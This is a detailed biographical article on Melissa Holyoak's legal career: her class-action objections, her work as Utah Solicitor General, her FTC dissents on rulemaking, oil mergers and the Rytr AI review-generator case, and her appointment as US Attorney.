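# Melissa Holyoak: Utah Solicitor General, FTC Commissioner and US Attorney

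## Legal career before the Federal Trade Commission, 2003–2024

Melissa Holyoak is an American lawyer and a Republican. She has been the Senate-confirmed United States Attorney for Utah since May 2026, after an interim appointment in November 2025. She previously served on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and as Utah's Solicitor General. For eight years before she entered state government, she worked for non-profit groups that contest class-action settlements. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group, and the result binds the group's members.

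Most of the dates below come from Holyoak's *Questionnaire for Non-Judicial Nominees*, which she gave the Senate Judiciary Committee in early 2026. Those for her present office come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Melissa Holyoak* (2026). That page incorrectly lists March 2025 as the month she joined the FTC. The FTC gives the date as 25 March 2024.

| Dates | Post | What the office does |
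|---|---|---|
| Sept 2003 – Apr 2008 | Associate, O'Melveny & Myers, Washington | The law firm represents large companies and financial institutions. |
| May – Nov 2010 | Assistant prosecutor, Columbia, Missouri | The office prosecutes breaches of city ordinances. |
| July 2012 – Oct 2015 | Senior counsel, Center for Class Action Fairness | The Center objects to class settlements that it considers unfair to class members. |
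| Oct 2015 – Feb 2019 | Senior attorney, Competitive Enterprise Institute | The Institute is a Washington think tank that housed the Center in these years. |
| Feb 2019 – Sept 2020 | President and general counsel, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute | This public interest law firm took over the Center's work. |
| Sept 2020 – Mar 2024 | Solicitor General of Utah | The Solicitor General directs the state attorney general's appeals and major constitutional cases. |
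| Mar 2024 – Nov 2025 | Commissioner, FTC | The FTC enforces federal consumer protection and competition law. |
| Since Nov 2025 | US Attorney's Office for Utah (interim head at first, confirmed as US Attorney in May 2026) | The US Attorney prosecutes federal crimes in Utah and represents the federal government there in civil cases. |

### Law school and first jobs

Holyoak earned her law degree from the University of Utah's S.J. Quinney College of Law in May 2003. The school's *Utah Law alumna Melissa Holyoak named nominee for Commissioner* (2023) gives the year as 2002, but the school wrote "JD '03" in 2024, and she joined the Utah bar in November 2003. As a student she worked in the US Attorney's Office for Utah, which she now heads. Holyoak wrote in *Melissa Holyoak Questionnaire* that in her last year there she argued before the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Utah,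 tried three misdemeanour cases and assisted at a felony bribery trial.

At O'Melveny & Myers she handled commercial and financial litigation, conducted internal investigations and advised prospective federal officials on their financial disclosures. Her husband was then at medical school in Baltimore, according to *Melissa Holyoak*, a copy of her Wikipedia article. Her Senate questionnaire lists paid jobs for the whole period from 2008 to April 2012, including consulting for law firms and contract work on disputed mortgages. This conflicts with the article's account that she was at home with young children for several years before 2012, if that means she stopped working entirely.

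Holyoak's official biography calls her a "former prosecutor" because of one of those jobs. For about six months in 2010, she prosecuted drug offences, theft and other violations of city ordinances in Columbia, Missouri. She was in court several days a week, but nearly all her cases ended in plea agreements, and she tried one alone, before a judge without a jury.

In July 2012 Holyoak joined the Center for Class Action Fairness, founded by Ted Frank, another former O'Melveny lawyer. She did nearly the same work for the next eight years, though her résumé lists three employers. The Center was a project of the Competitive Enterprise Institute from October 2015 to January 2019, then moved to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which she co-founded. She represented objectors without charge and argued in four federal appeals courts. In the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *From the University of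 Utah to the national stage* (2024), Frank says that he and Holyoak investigated settlements and went after lawyers who structured the deals to benefit themselves.

Press coverage that she listed for the Senate suggests mixed results. In February 2017, an appeals court sent a $10 million settlement over a data breach at Target back to the trial court, where the objector failed to persuade the judge three months later. Also that February, a revised settlement over Southwest Airlines drink vouchers tripled the class's awards and cut the lawyers' fees.

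### How a class settlement wins approval

Most lawsuits end when the two sides agree. A class action can't, because the agreement disposes of the claims of people who took no part in the talks, so a judge has to approve it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2023), from the Google case that Holyoak fought for years, shows each step:

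1. The lawyers for the named plaintiffs ("class counsel") and the defendant agree on what the defendant will pay or change, and on the release, which is the list of claims that class members give up in return.
2. The judge grants preliminary approval and provisionally certifies the group as a class.
3. An administrator notifies the members, and state and federal officials also receive notice. In the Google case the notices, mostly advertisements, reached 83% of an estimated 193 million people.
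4. Members have until a deadline to claim money, opt out or object. Of the 193 million, 2,564,682 claimed, 2,530 opted out and two objected.
5. After a hearing, the judge may approve the settlement only on finding it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Judges in California weigh eight factors, such as the strength of the case, the risk of going on, the amount on offer and the members' reaction.
6. The judge also decides what class counsel may take as a fee. Approval binds every member who did not opt out, including those who never heard of the case.

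Once a class action settlement has been negotiated, nobody who negotiated it has a reason to criticise it. Class counsel collect their fee only if it goes through. The defendant wants the release, and cares far more about the total cost than about how the lawyers and the class divide the money. Frank and Holyoak told the Supreme Court in their *Reply Brief* (2018) that the defendant "avoids liability risk at pennies on the dollar". A class member with a few dollars at stake has no reason to hire a lawyer, or even to read the terms.

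The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, tells trial judges to look for "subtle signs" that class counsel have put their own interests ahead of the class's. One sign is that counsel receive a disproportionate share of the settlement, or are well paid while the class gets no money. Another is a "clear sailing" arrangement, in which the defendant promises not to contest counsel's fee. A third is that any part of the fee the judge refuses goes back to the defendant instead of to the class.

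An objector is a class member who asks the court to reject or change the settlement. Without one, nobody at the hearing opposes it. If the objection enlarges the fund, the court can pay the objector's lawyers out of it. But an objector can also abuse the role by holding up a settlement and then dropping the objection for a share of the fees. Holyoak wrote in 2020 that opponents often accused the Center of this, but that it had never withdrawn an objection in exchange for payment.

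### Frank v. Gaos

Her Supreme Court case concerned Google's search engine. When a user clicked on a search result, Google sent the destination site a "referrer header" containing the search terms. The plaintiffs sued in 2010, saying this broke the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that bars communications providers from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored messages.

Google settled for $8.5 million and agreed to add disclosures to three of its web pages, but it could keep sending the headers. Class counsel were to receive $2.125 million, a quarter of the fund. About $5.3 million was to go to six organisations for work on privacy, and class members other than the named plaintiffs were to receive nothing. The payment to the six organisations was a cy pres award, which is settlement money that goes to third parties, usually charities or universities, instead of to class members.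 The term comes from trust law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Frank v. Gaos*, the practice has little legal basis in class actions, since the federal rule on class actions does not mention it and the idea goes back largely to a student comment in a 1972 law review.

Holyoak and Frank, both class members, objected in August 2014. They argued that an ordinary claims process could pay members. If it could not, they said, the court should not have certified a class, since members would be giving up their claims for nothing. They also objected to the choice of recipients, which, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *In re Google Referrer Header Privacy Litigation*, included class counsel's alma maters and groups that Google already funded.

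The small size of any individual payment supported the other side's case. *Class Action Settlements*, by Mayer Brown, the law firm that represented Google, puts the class at 129 million people, so an equal split of $5.3 million would have paid each about four cents. Legal aid groups argued more generally, in a brief hosted on the National Legal Aid and Defender Association's website, that such awards are a reasonable use of a judge's discretion where cash payments are not feasible, and that legal aid groups make suitable recipients. The trial judge, Edward Davila, approved the settlement in March 2015. The Ninth Circuit affirmed his decision in August 2017, ruling that a prior connection between a recipient and the lawyers or parties did not by itself disqualify the recipient.

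The Supreme Court took the case in April 2018 to decide whether a settlement that pays third parties and gives class members no direct relief can be "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Frank argued it that October. Holyoak, who had helped edit the briefs, sat beside him at counsel's table. The cover of the *Reply Brief for Petitioners* lists her as both a petitioner and one of the lawyers.

The justices did not answer the question. Their unsigned opinion of 20 March 2019, which Justia's *Frank v. Gaos, 586 U.S. ___ (2019)* (2019) summarises, addressed standing, the rule that a plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury. A court cannot approve a settlement if no named plaintiff has standing, because it then has no jurisdiction over the case. Judge Davila had let the federal claim go ahead under a Ninth Circuit precedent that treated the violation of a statutory right as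 a sufficient injury. The Supreme Court had since rejected that idea in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), and no court had reconsidered the Google plaintiffs' standing after that decision. The justices therefore vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back.

Only Justice Clarence Thomas reached the merits. He would have reversed approval of the settlement because cy pres payments "are not a form of relief to the absent class members". He added that counsel's willingness to settle for no relief to the class while securing significant benefits for themselves strongly suggested inadequate representation (quoted in KMK Law's *Supreme Court Sidesteps Cy Pres Challenge*).

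The Utah Attorney General's Office calls Holyoak "one of the successful petitioners" in the case. She and Frank wanted the Ninth Circuit's ruling set aside, and the Court vacated it, but it did not adopt their argument. The Court ruled on a ground that the federal government had urged, as Mann noted in *Justices sidestep decision on propriety of "cy pres" class-action settlements*, and opponents of these settlements had to wait for another case. Holyoak's own institute did not claim a victory on the point. In its press release, *SCOTUS Punts in Cy Pres Case* (2019), Frank said the decision "simply delays the day of reckoning".

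The class gained more from the later proceedings. Judge Davila found that the plaintiffs had standing after all and could now pursue state-law claims he had dismissed in 2012. The parties negotiated again, agreed in principle in October 2021, and won final approval on 16 October 2023.

| | First settlement (approved 2015) | Second settlement (approved 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Total fund | $8.5 million | $23 million |
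| Class counsel's fee | $2.125 million (25%) | $5.75 million (25%) |
| To class members | $0 | Over $16 million |
| Cy pres | About $5.3 million to six organisations | Only a remainder too small to distribute |
| Google's practice | Continues, with disclosures | Continues, with disclosures |

Judge Davila thought it "arguable" whether the increase in the fund came directly from the objectors' appeals. But he found that without those appeals the first settlement would have stood and the class would have received nothing, so he awarded the objectors' lawyers $793,500. That is about 3.5% of the total fund. He described it as 4.6%, which is its share of the $17.25 million increase that the objectors claimed credit for.

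The second settlement also bears on the question the Supreme Court left open. The court estimated that each claimant would receive about $7.16, though dividing the money left after fees by the number of claims gives closer to $6.40. Payments of that size were possible because only about 1.3% of the class filed claims. At the same rate, the original $5.3 million would have come to roughly $3 per claimant before the cost of handling claims, a small sum but more than four cents. The low rate also meant that some 190 million people gave up their claims and received no money. Holyoak had left for Utah a year before the parties reached the new agreement.

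### The Florida tire case

Her last prominent objection went badly. Tire buyers had brought a class action in federal court in Florida against National Tire and Battery and its affiliate TBC Corp., alleging that they had sold millions of tires without registering them with the manufacturers or giving customers the forms to do it themselves. Federal law requires registration so that manufacturers can reach drivers when they recall a tire. The companies agreed to change their practices and to pay $7,500 to the two named plaintiffs and $645,000 in lawyers' fees and costs. The rest of the class would get no money.

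This appeared to be the kind of settlement the Center existed to fight. Holyoak, who had bought tires from a TBC subsidiary without receiving a form, objected that the lawyers were collecting hundreds of thousands of dollars while customers got only "cosmetic" changes in business practice. She also argued repeatedly, and wrongly, that the settlement extinguished customers' right to sue for damages. The mistake was central to her case, because a settlement that pays class members nothing is much easier to defend if they keep their claims for money. Class members in the Google settlement, by contrast, had given up their claims.

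She withdrew that argument when the plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out the error, but kept the rest of the objection. Magistrate Judge William Matthewman approved the settlement on 1 September 2020 and ordered her to explain why he should not sanction her. The Salt Lake Tribune reported his order a week later in *Utah's new solicitor general facing potential court sanctions*, just as Utah announced her appointment. Matthewman called her statements "patently false" and her attitude "quite cavalier", and said the flaw would have been obvious "to a first-year law student" who had read the settlement. He was concerned that she might have meant to mislead him, and wrote that if her conduct was not intentional, it "appears to be reckless or negligent".

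Holyoak answered that she had misread the document. She called the error embarrassing and "an honest mistake with no improper purpose", and said she thought the national publicity was punishment enough. She apologised, withdrew the whole objection and offered $3,750 for the time the plaintiffs' lawyers had spent on her error. Matthewman accepted and imposed no sanctions, as The Salt Lake Tribune reported in *Utah solicitor general apologizes, agrees to pay $3,750 for erroneous court filing*. He found that she had not intended to deceive anyone or cause delay, though she had delayed the case substantially.

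He did not take back the criticism of her work, writing that she had been "overzealous" and had perhaps filed in haste without reading the agreement carefully. According to KSL's *New Utah solicitor general apologizes for mistake, avoids sanctions in Florida case*, he did not dispute that some class settlements deserve objections or that the Center serves a good purpose, and for that reason he wanted its objections to be accurate.

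### Solicitor General of Utah

Attorney General Sean Reyes appointed Holyoak as Utah Solicitor General in September 2020. The Utah Attorney General's Office (2020) described the Solicitor General as the law officer directly below the attorney general. She oversaw four divisions. The criminal appeals division defends convictions and sentences, and the civil appeals division handles the state's other cases in the higher courts. The constitutional defence and special litigation division defends state laws, such as Utah's abortion ban, and sues the federal government. The antitrust and data privacy division brings competition cases and reviews mergers.

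Holyoak told the Senate that she spent "the vast majority" of her time supervising litigation. She argued for the state in the Tenth Circuit in the death penalty case of Taberone Honie. She was lead counsel, for a party or in support of one, on 16 Supreme Court dockets, but has never argued there. Her name on a case from these years therefore does not necessarily mean that she argued it.

The best known case is *Utah v. Google*. Thirty-nine states sued Google in federal court in California in 2021, with Utah as one of five lead states. They alleged that Google had unlawfully monopolised app distribution through its Play Store, the app store for Android phones, and in-app payment processing. Holyoak led Utah's work on the case, supervising the lawyers, hiring outside counsel, reviewing briefs, attending hearings and taking part in the settlement talks. In September 2023, the states announced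 a tentative settlement covering all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Holyoak, then a nominee to the FTC, called it "a tremendous win for consumers" that month in *Statement of Melissa Holyoak* (2023). The settlement was still awaiting court approval in early 2026.

Utah was not a party to the parallel lawsuit accusing Apple of anticompetitive conduct over its App Store, but Holyoak wrote and filed two amicus (non-party) briefs in the case on behalf of 35 states. In three other multistate antitrust suits, two against Google and one against Meta, she described her role only as supervising Utah's participation.

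Much of the office's remaining effort went into lawsuits against the Biden administration. In *Utah v. EPA*, the state challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's rejection of its plan for limiting ozone pollution that drifts into other states. The Attorney General's Office said in 2023 that Holyoak was leading that challenge in the Tenth Circuit. She did not include it in the list of her ten most significant cases that she gave the Senate, but she did include four other suits against the federal government. She was Utah's lead counsel in two of them, and the state argued in both that officials had exceeded their authority under a statute. One challenged the size of two national monuments, which together cover 3.23 million acres. A judge dismissed it after she left, and the state appealed. The other, which Utah led for 24 states, challenged a Labor Department rule that let pension managers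 weigh environmental and social factors. The trial court ruled against the states, and that case too was on appeal in early 2026. Texas and Louisiana led the remaining two suits, over immigration and over oil and gas leases, and she oversaw Utah's part in them.

Her most direct courtroom role among the technology cases was against TikTok. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection accused the company of unconscionable and deceptive practices, saying its algorithms were addictive and harmful to children. Holyoak oversaw the choice of outside counsel and the development of the investigation and the complaint. TikTok had not complied with a series of subpoenas, so the Division went to court separately in 2023 to enforce them, and Holyoak argued that matter herself. It raised the new question of whether a company must still answer an investigator's subpoena after the state has filed a related lawsuit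 against it. Judge Mark Kouris ordered TikTok to comply, and the Utah Supreme Court refused to put his order on hold. The consumer protection claims were still pending two years after she left the office.

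## Appointment to the FTC and dissents on the agency's powers

Five commissioners run the FTC. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and they serve staggered seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. According to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*, three usually come from the president's party and two from the opposition.

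By spring 2023 both Republican seats were empty. Democrats Lina Khan, who chaired the agency, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya held the other three, so President Biden could not add another Democrat. He could have left the seats vacant or looked for independents, but by custom presidents fill them with people the other party's Senate leader suggests. In July 2023 he nominated Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, then Solicitor General of Virginia. Holyoak had her Senate hearing that September. The Senate confirmed her on 7 March 2024, and she took office on 25 March.

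Holyoak served the rest of the seven-year term of Christine Wilson, a Republican who had resigned in 2023. The term ended on 25 September 2025, but the FTC Act lets a commissioner stay on until a successor takes office. Nobody had replaced Holyoak by then, so she served nearly eight more weeks before leaving to become US Attorney.

### Her argument about authority

Holyoak voted against two major rules within five weeks of joining the FTC. She explained those votes in *A Path Forward on Privacy, Advertising, and AI* (2024), a speech to an advertising industry conference that September. She argued that an agency has only the powers Congress gave it, even if it might do more good with broader ones.

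One of her reasons was constitutional. Congress makes the laws, and the courts have shown that they will stop agencies from doing so. She also made the practical argument that a statute reflects a balance Congress struck, and that an agency that departs from it is more likely to write rules with harmful side effects. The FTC wanted Congress to restore its power to recover money in federal court for first-time violations of Section 5, the part of the FTC Act that bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. She worried that Congress might refuse, or cut the agency's budget, if it thought the FTC ignored the law. After the FTC's burst of ambitious rulemaking in the 1970s, Congress withheld funding, closed the agency for several days and did not reauthorise it for fourteen years.

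One fairly obscure example concerned civil penalties, which the FTC can seek from a company that knows its conduct is unlawful. To establish that knowledge, the agency had been mailing stock notices to hundreds of firms at a time, with short descriptions of past cases, some from the 1940s. Holyoak called it "backdoor rulemaking" to penalise a company based on such a notice when its conduct was quite different from that in the cases described.

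The commissioners disagreed over what the FTC's statutes allow, though none claimed that the agency may go beyond them. Holyoak's general argument is therefore only as strong as her reading of each statute. The FTC approved all four measures below by 3–2, with Holyoak and Ferguson dissenting.

### Health apps

A 2009 law, the Recovery Act, requires vendors of "personal health records" that fall outside HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, to notify the FTC and the people affected when the security of those records is breached. In April 2024 the FTC amended its Health Breach Notification Rule to extend this duty to most health and fitness apps.

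The extension depended on a single phrase in the definition of a "health care provider". The Recovery Act protects health information that a provider, among others, has created or received. The definition covers hospitals and similar institutions, doctors and other medical professionals, and "any other person furnishing health care services or supplies". The majority put app developers in the last group. By Holyoak's account, it argued that her narrower reading would make the phrase redundant, and that the federal health department already defined "health care" broadly.

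In her *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she answered that a catch-all at the end of a list covers only things similar to the items before it, and that an app developer is not much like a hospital. She also found the new definition circular. A developer would hold protected records because it had received information from a health care provider, namely itself.

Her second objection concerned the requirement that a record's information "can be drawn from multiple sources". Under the amended rule, an app needs only the "technical capacity" to draw information from several sources, even if just one supplies health information. Holyoak said this made the requirement meaningless. Her argument is only partly convincing, because "can be drawn" also refers to what is possible. Her stronger point was that the Act refers to health information, while the rule counts information of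 any kind, which nearly every app can collect from more than one place.

The majority explained that the rule would cover only apps "more than tangentially relating to health", a limit meant to keep ordinary shops out. Holyoak asked whether a gas station that sells Advil and has a loyalty app would be covered if it added cough syrup and pregnancy tests. The uncertainty matters because companies under the rule must tell their service providers that it covers them, even if they never suffer a breach, so a company that wrongly assumes it is exempt violates the rule every day. The majority had also left this limit out of the draft released for public comment.

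Holyoak shared the aim of protecting health data, but she thought the old rule could already apply to many of these apps. The FTC had used it in 2023 against GoodRx, a digital healthcare platform. The amended rule took effect in July 2024.

### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars employees from working for a competitor after they leave. The FTC estimated that about 30 million Americans, one worker in five, had signed one. In April 2024 it banned almost all of them, including most of those already in force.

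Section 5 does not mention rulemaking. The majority relied instead on section 6(g), which lets the FTC "make rules and regulations for the purpose of carrying out" the Act. In her *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), Khan read those words literally, arguing that because the Act directs the FTC to prevent unfair methods of competition, the FTC can write rules to prevent them. A federal appeals court had accepted this reading in 1973, in a case about octane labels on gasoline pumps, and another followed it in 1983.

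The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) on the ban argues that section 6(g) covers only the agency's internal procedures. Section 5 describes in detail how the FTC brings a case against a particular company. Section 6 is mostly a list of powers to investigate, and the phrase about rules comes right after a power to "classify corporations". When Congress wanted an agency's rules to bind the public in that era, it usually attached a penalty for breaking them, and section 6(g) has none. The FTC issued no such rules until 1962. The agency's own estimate was that the ban would cost employers at least $400 billion over ten years. Holyoak quoted the Supreme Court's remark that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", and thought it very unlikely that Congress had granted so large a power in so minor a clause.

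Later changes to the Act are the hardest evidence for Holyoak to explain. In 1975 Congress set stricter procedures for consumer protection rules and wrote an exception for them into section 6(g). Khan argued that Congress would not have needed to exempt binding rules if the section covered only internal procedure. Holyoak generally answered that Congress had preserved whatever authority the FTC had to make competition rules, without deciding whether it had any. She also thought it odd that Congress would require careful fact-finding for consumer rules but not for competition rules, which depend even more on the facts.

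Holyoak also found the economic evidence too weak for a general ban. She quoted a 2019 review in which an FTC economist warned that the more credible studies covered narrow groups, such as executives or Hawaii technology workers. She accepted that non-competes can hold down wages and keep new firms out of a market, but thought they encourage employers to train people. She said she would support suing over individual agreements that harmed competition.

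The courts disagreed too, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Courts Split on Legality of the FTC's Non-Compete Rule* describes. In August 2024 a Texas judge struck the ban down nationwide before it took effect, accepting the argument that section 6(g) authorises only procedural rules. A Florida judge blocked it for one plaintiff, reasoning that a ban this sweeping needed clearer permission from Congress. A third court had declined to block it.

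The FTC appealed, but dropped its appeals under Republican leadership on 5 September 2025, so no appeals court settled the point. In the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, Ferguson called the rule "unlawful six ways from Sunday". He said a better approach was the action the FTC had taken the day before against the non-competes of one company, Gateway Pet Memorial Services. Slaughter objected that the evidence behind the rule showed how non-competes keep workers from changing jobs.

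### The oil mergers

The other two dissents concerned consent orders, settlements that bind a company to the FTC's terms without a trial. In May 2024 the agency let Exxon buy the oil producer Pioneer for $64.5 billion, provided that Exxon kept Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, off its board. That September it let Chevron buy Hess on similar terms, which kept Hess's chief executive, John Hess, off Chevron's board.

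The majority relied on a theory of "coordinated effects", under which a merger can be unlawful if it makes it easier for the remaining firms in a market to hold back output together. The FTC alleged that Sheffield had exchanged hundreds of text messages with representatives of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and had tried to bring Texas production into line with OPEC's. It argued that a seat on Exxon's board would give him a larger platform. The FTC also accused Hess of sending OPEC supportive messages. The *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* on the Chevron deal cited reports that OPEC and its allies were about to raise production as American supply grew. Khan saw this as the kind of rivalry that antitrust law exists to protect.

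The FTC may issue a complaint only if it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law. In her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) on Exxon, Holyoak argued that the majority had no such reason. She said the companies' combined share of the world oil market was far too small to make collusion easier, and that Pioneer was not a "maverick", a disruptive competitor whose disappearance would help the others coordinate. She also argued that Sheffield would have less influence as one of twelve directors than he had as a chief executive, and that even by the FTC's account he had not succeeded in coordinating anything in that role. She also found the Chevron case weak. Jenkins (2024) quotes her as saying that the merged company would control two percent of the global market, so that cutting its output "would hardly remove a drop from the metaphorical bucket".

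Sheffield told the FTC that by "capital discipline" he meant returning cash to shareholders, and that asking the Texas oil regulator to limit production was lawful lobbying. The majority replied that his own messages did not always fit this account. One remark the FTC quoted, that he was using OPEC's tactics "to get a bigger OPEC+ done", makes his intentions look worse. But the legal test is what the merger would change, and he had already sent those messages while running Pioneer.

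Holyoak also objected to how the FTC had obtained the orders. Exxon wanted to close its deal and had little reason to fight for a prospective director. Sheffield was named 47 times in an eight-page complaint, yet he was not a party to the settlement that barred him from the board. Holyoak had raised a similar objection to class settlements for years. Settling also let the majority develop new legal theories without having to defend them before a judge.

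The majority made both orders final in January 2025, days before President Trump's inauguration. In July the FTC, by then entirely Republican, voted 3–0 to set aside the Exxon order, and it set aside the Chevron order too. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* quotes Holyoak's dissents repeatedly and says that no court would have found the Exxon merger unlawful. Sheffield had sued, but his case was on hold and Exxon agreed to drop the restrictions, so no court reviewed either the original Exxon order or its reversal.

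### From dissent to majority

On his first day in office, Trump made Ferguson chairman. Holyoak welcomed the change ten days later in *A New Season at the FTC* (2025). Her view of the agency's powers stayed largely the same, but she could now help set its policy. She wanted the FTC to resume clearing harmless mergers early, stop sending letters warning companies that they would close deals "at their own risk", and more readily accept the sale of part of a business as a remedy. She still praised the previous leadership's successful challenges to the Tapestry–Capri and Kroger–Albertsons mergers.

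She was less cautious about social media. Holyoak said that dominant platforms had suppressed certain speech and viewpoints, and that the FTC should use its existing powers against them. Her position raised the question of whether those powers cover a platform's decisions about speech, and she had pressed the Democrats to answer questions of this kind.

Khan resigned within weeks, leaving two members from each party. In March 2025 Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya. By law he could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but he said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In a statement that MLex (2025) published in May, the two objected to the plan to undo the Exxon order and said the plan showed why the FTC needs minority commissioners. From outside the agency, they could not question staff or find out whether the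 White House had intervened. Holyoak was a minority commissioner when she wrote her Exxon dissents.

Slaughter sued, and lower courts ordered her reinstatement. She returned briefly in September 2025, before the Supreme Court let her removal stand while it considered the case. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump, six to three. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) holds that the FTC exercises executive power, which belongs to the president, so he must be able to dismiss its commissioners at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about another fired FTC commissioner. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Constitution contains no provision on removal of this kind and that the majority had upset more than a century of law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

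Holyoak had also invoked the separation of powers in her non-compete dissent, but to defend Congress's power to make law. She did not discuss who may fire a commissioner. The Court's ruling on removal did not address the limit of three seats per party that had led Biden to nominate her, but a president who can dismiss the other party's commissioners at will has much less reason to appoint any.

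## Artificial intelligence cases and speeches at the FTC

Holyoak supported FTC cases against companies that misled customers about AI products, but opposed holding a company responsible because other people might use its AI product to mislead someone. She took both positions on 25 September 2024, when the agency announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. The commissioners approved four of them unanimously (FTC, 2024). They approved the fifth, against a company called Rytr, by 3–2, with Holyoak and Ferguson dissenting.

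### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts and story plots. In April 2021 it added one called "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user picked a language, a tone such as "critical" or "convincing" and a level of creativity, typed in a few keywords, and received up to three drafts to copy. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool produced a review in which a delighted dog owner said their pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Unlimited use of all 43 functions cost $29 a month.

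The FTC's figures came from Rytr's records. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated over 10,000 reviews, 114 had generated over 1,000, and 630 had generated over 100. One subscriber generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or over 1,200 a day. Another generated more than 83,000 reviews for packing and moving companies.

The majority concluded that the feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use". Its best argument combined the volume of drafts with their invented details. Someone faking reviews would want thousands and could post them unedited, while an honest customer needs only one review of a product and would have to correct the inventions. Consumer Reports (2024) agreed, telling the FTC that misleading and fraudulent reviews were overwhelmingly the tool's most likely use. But the figures cover only heavy users, and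 the FTC did not say how many people had used the feature to write just one or two reviews.

Rytr settled by agreeing not to sell any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose, according to the Federal Register (2024). The order would generally last 20 years and would allow Rytr to keep selling its other tools. The company had already withdrawn the review feature.

### Applying the unfairness test

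The FTC charged Rytr with an unfair practice and, separately, with giving others the means to deceive. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The majority argued that fake reviews injure consumers, who waste money, and honest businesses, which lose sales. Holyoak answered that the FTC had not identified a single draft that anyone had posted and had assumed that users copied the drafts without correcting them. If injury was likely, she wrote, the agency should have been able to find at least one false review that had reached consumers.

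This was a gap in the case, but it may not have been fatal, because the Act also covers likely injury. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the bulk drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used". Whoever generated 39,200 handbag reviews in a month probably published at least some of them.

She did not contest the second condition. The majority said shoppers could not reasonably avoid the harm because the reviews looked just like real ones.

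She objected mainly that the FTC had not weighed the tool's benefits. The FTC claimed there were none, while acknowledging that the tool wrote reviews quickly and with little effort. Holyoak thought saving people time was an obvious benefit. Some customers might post an honest review only because they had help writing it, which would also benefit other shoppers and honest businesses. Even an inaccurate draft could be useful, she argued. The dog shampoo customer might read that shedding had gone down, remember that it had gone up, and say so in the review.

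These benefits are plausible, but Holyoak had no more evidence of how often they occurred than the majority had for its claim that they did not exist. She also cited the convenience of unlimited writing across more than 40 functions, which is a weak argument against the order because it left the other functions alone.

Holyoak thought a complete ban on review tools was excessive, even if Rytr had broken the law. She worried that other AI developers would read the settlement as a warning, although no judge had ruled on the legal theory behind it. She had made the same complaint about the oil merger settlements.

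The FTC made the order final on 16 December 2024, again by 3–2. In public comments, three consumer and privacy groups wanted Rytr to restrict output when a prompt was clearly meant for generating reviews in bulk. In its replies (2024), the FTC considered the ban broad enough. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two technology trade groups wanted the case dropped. The FTC told them that the case was "narrowly focused" on Rytr's facts and did not make every review generator unlawful.

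### Supplying the means to deceive

The other charge relied on a theory called "means and instrumentalities", which makes a company liable for supplying others with the tools to deceive. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), which Holyoak joined, traces the theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case. A clothing company that had falsely labelled its goods as wool argued that it had deceived nobody, since the shops that bought them knew the truth. The Court held the company responsible anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

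According to Ferguson, the theory usually applies to suppliers of products that are deceptive in themselves or have no lawful purpose, such as mislabelled art or punch boards made for illegal lotteries, and to suppliers of false marketing material that sellers then repeat. He argued that if a product has both honest and dishonest uses, the FTC must at least show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use it to break the law, because otherwise the agency could prosecute the makers of pencils and word processors.

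The majority responded to the pencil comparison by arguing that Rytr's review feature, unlike a pencil, had almost no honest use. Ferguson said he might have supported the complaint if that were true. Much of the dispute was therefore about facts nobody had established.

Holyoak added that Rytr itself had not misrepresented anything. Its users chose a review's tone, whether it should be favourable, and whether to post it. If they reviewed something they had never tried, they were the ones lying. She also noted that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr tracked what happened to the drafts. Still, the company's records showed single accounts generating tens of thousands of reviews, which is some reason to think it should have suspected what they were for.

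### The FTC reverses itself

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners left, voted 2–0 to set it aside, and Rytr consented. Holyoak had left five weeks earlier.

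The FTC gave much the same reasons as the two dissents. It found that the complaint had not shown a likely injury, had not properly weighed the benefits, and did not fit any recognised version of the means and instrumentalities theory. The usage figures came closest to showing what Rytr knew, but the complaint did not connect them to unlawful use. The FTC reasoned that because the order corrected no violation, it did not benefit the public and any burden on innovation was undue. The agency gave no example of an AI product the order had held back.

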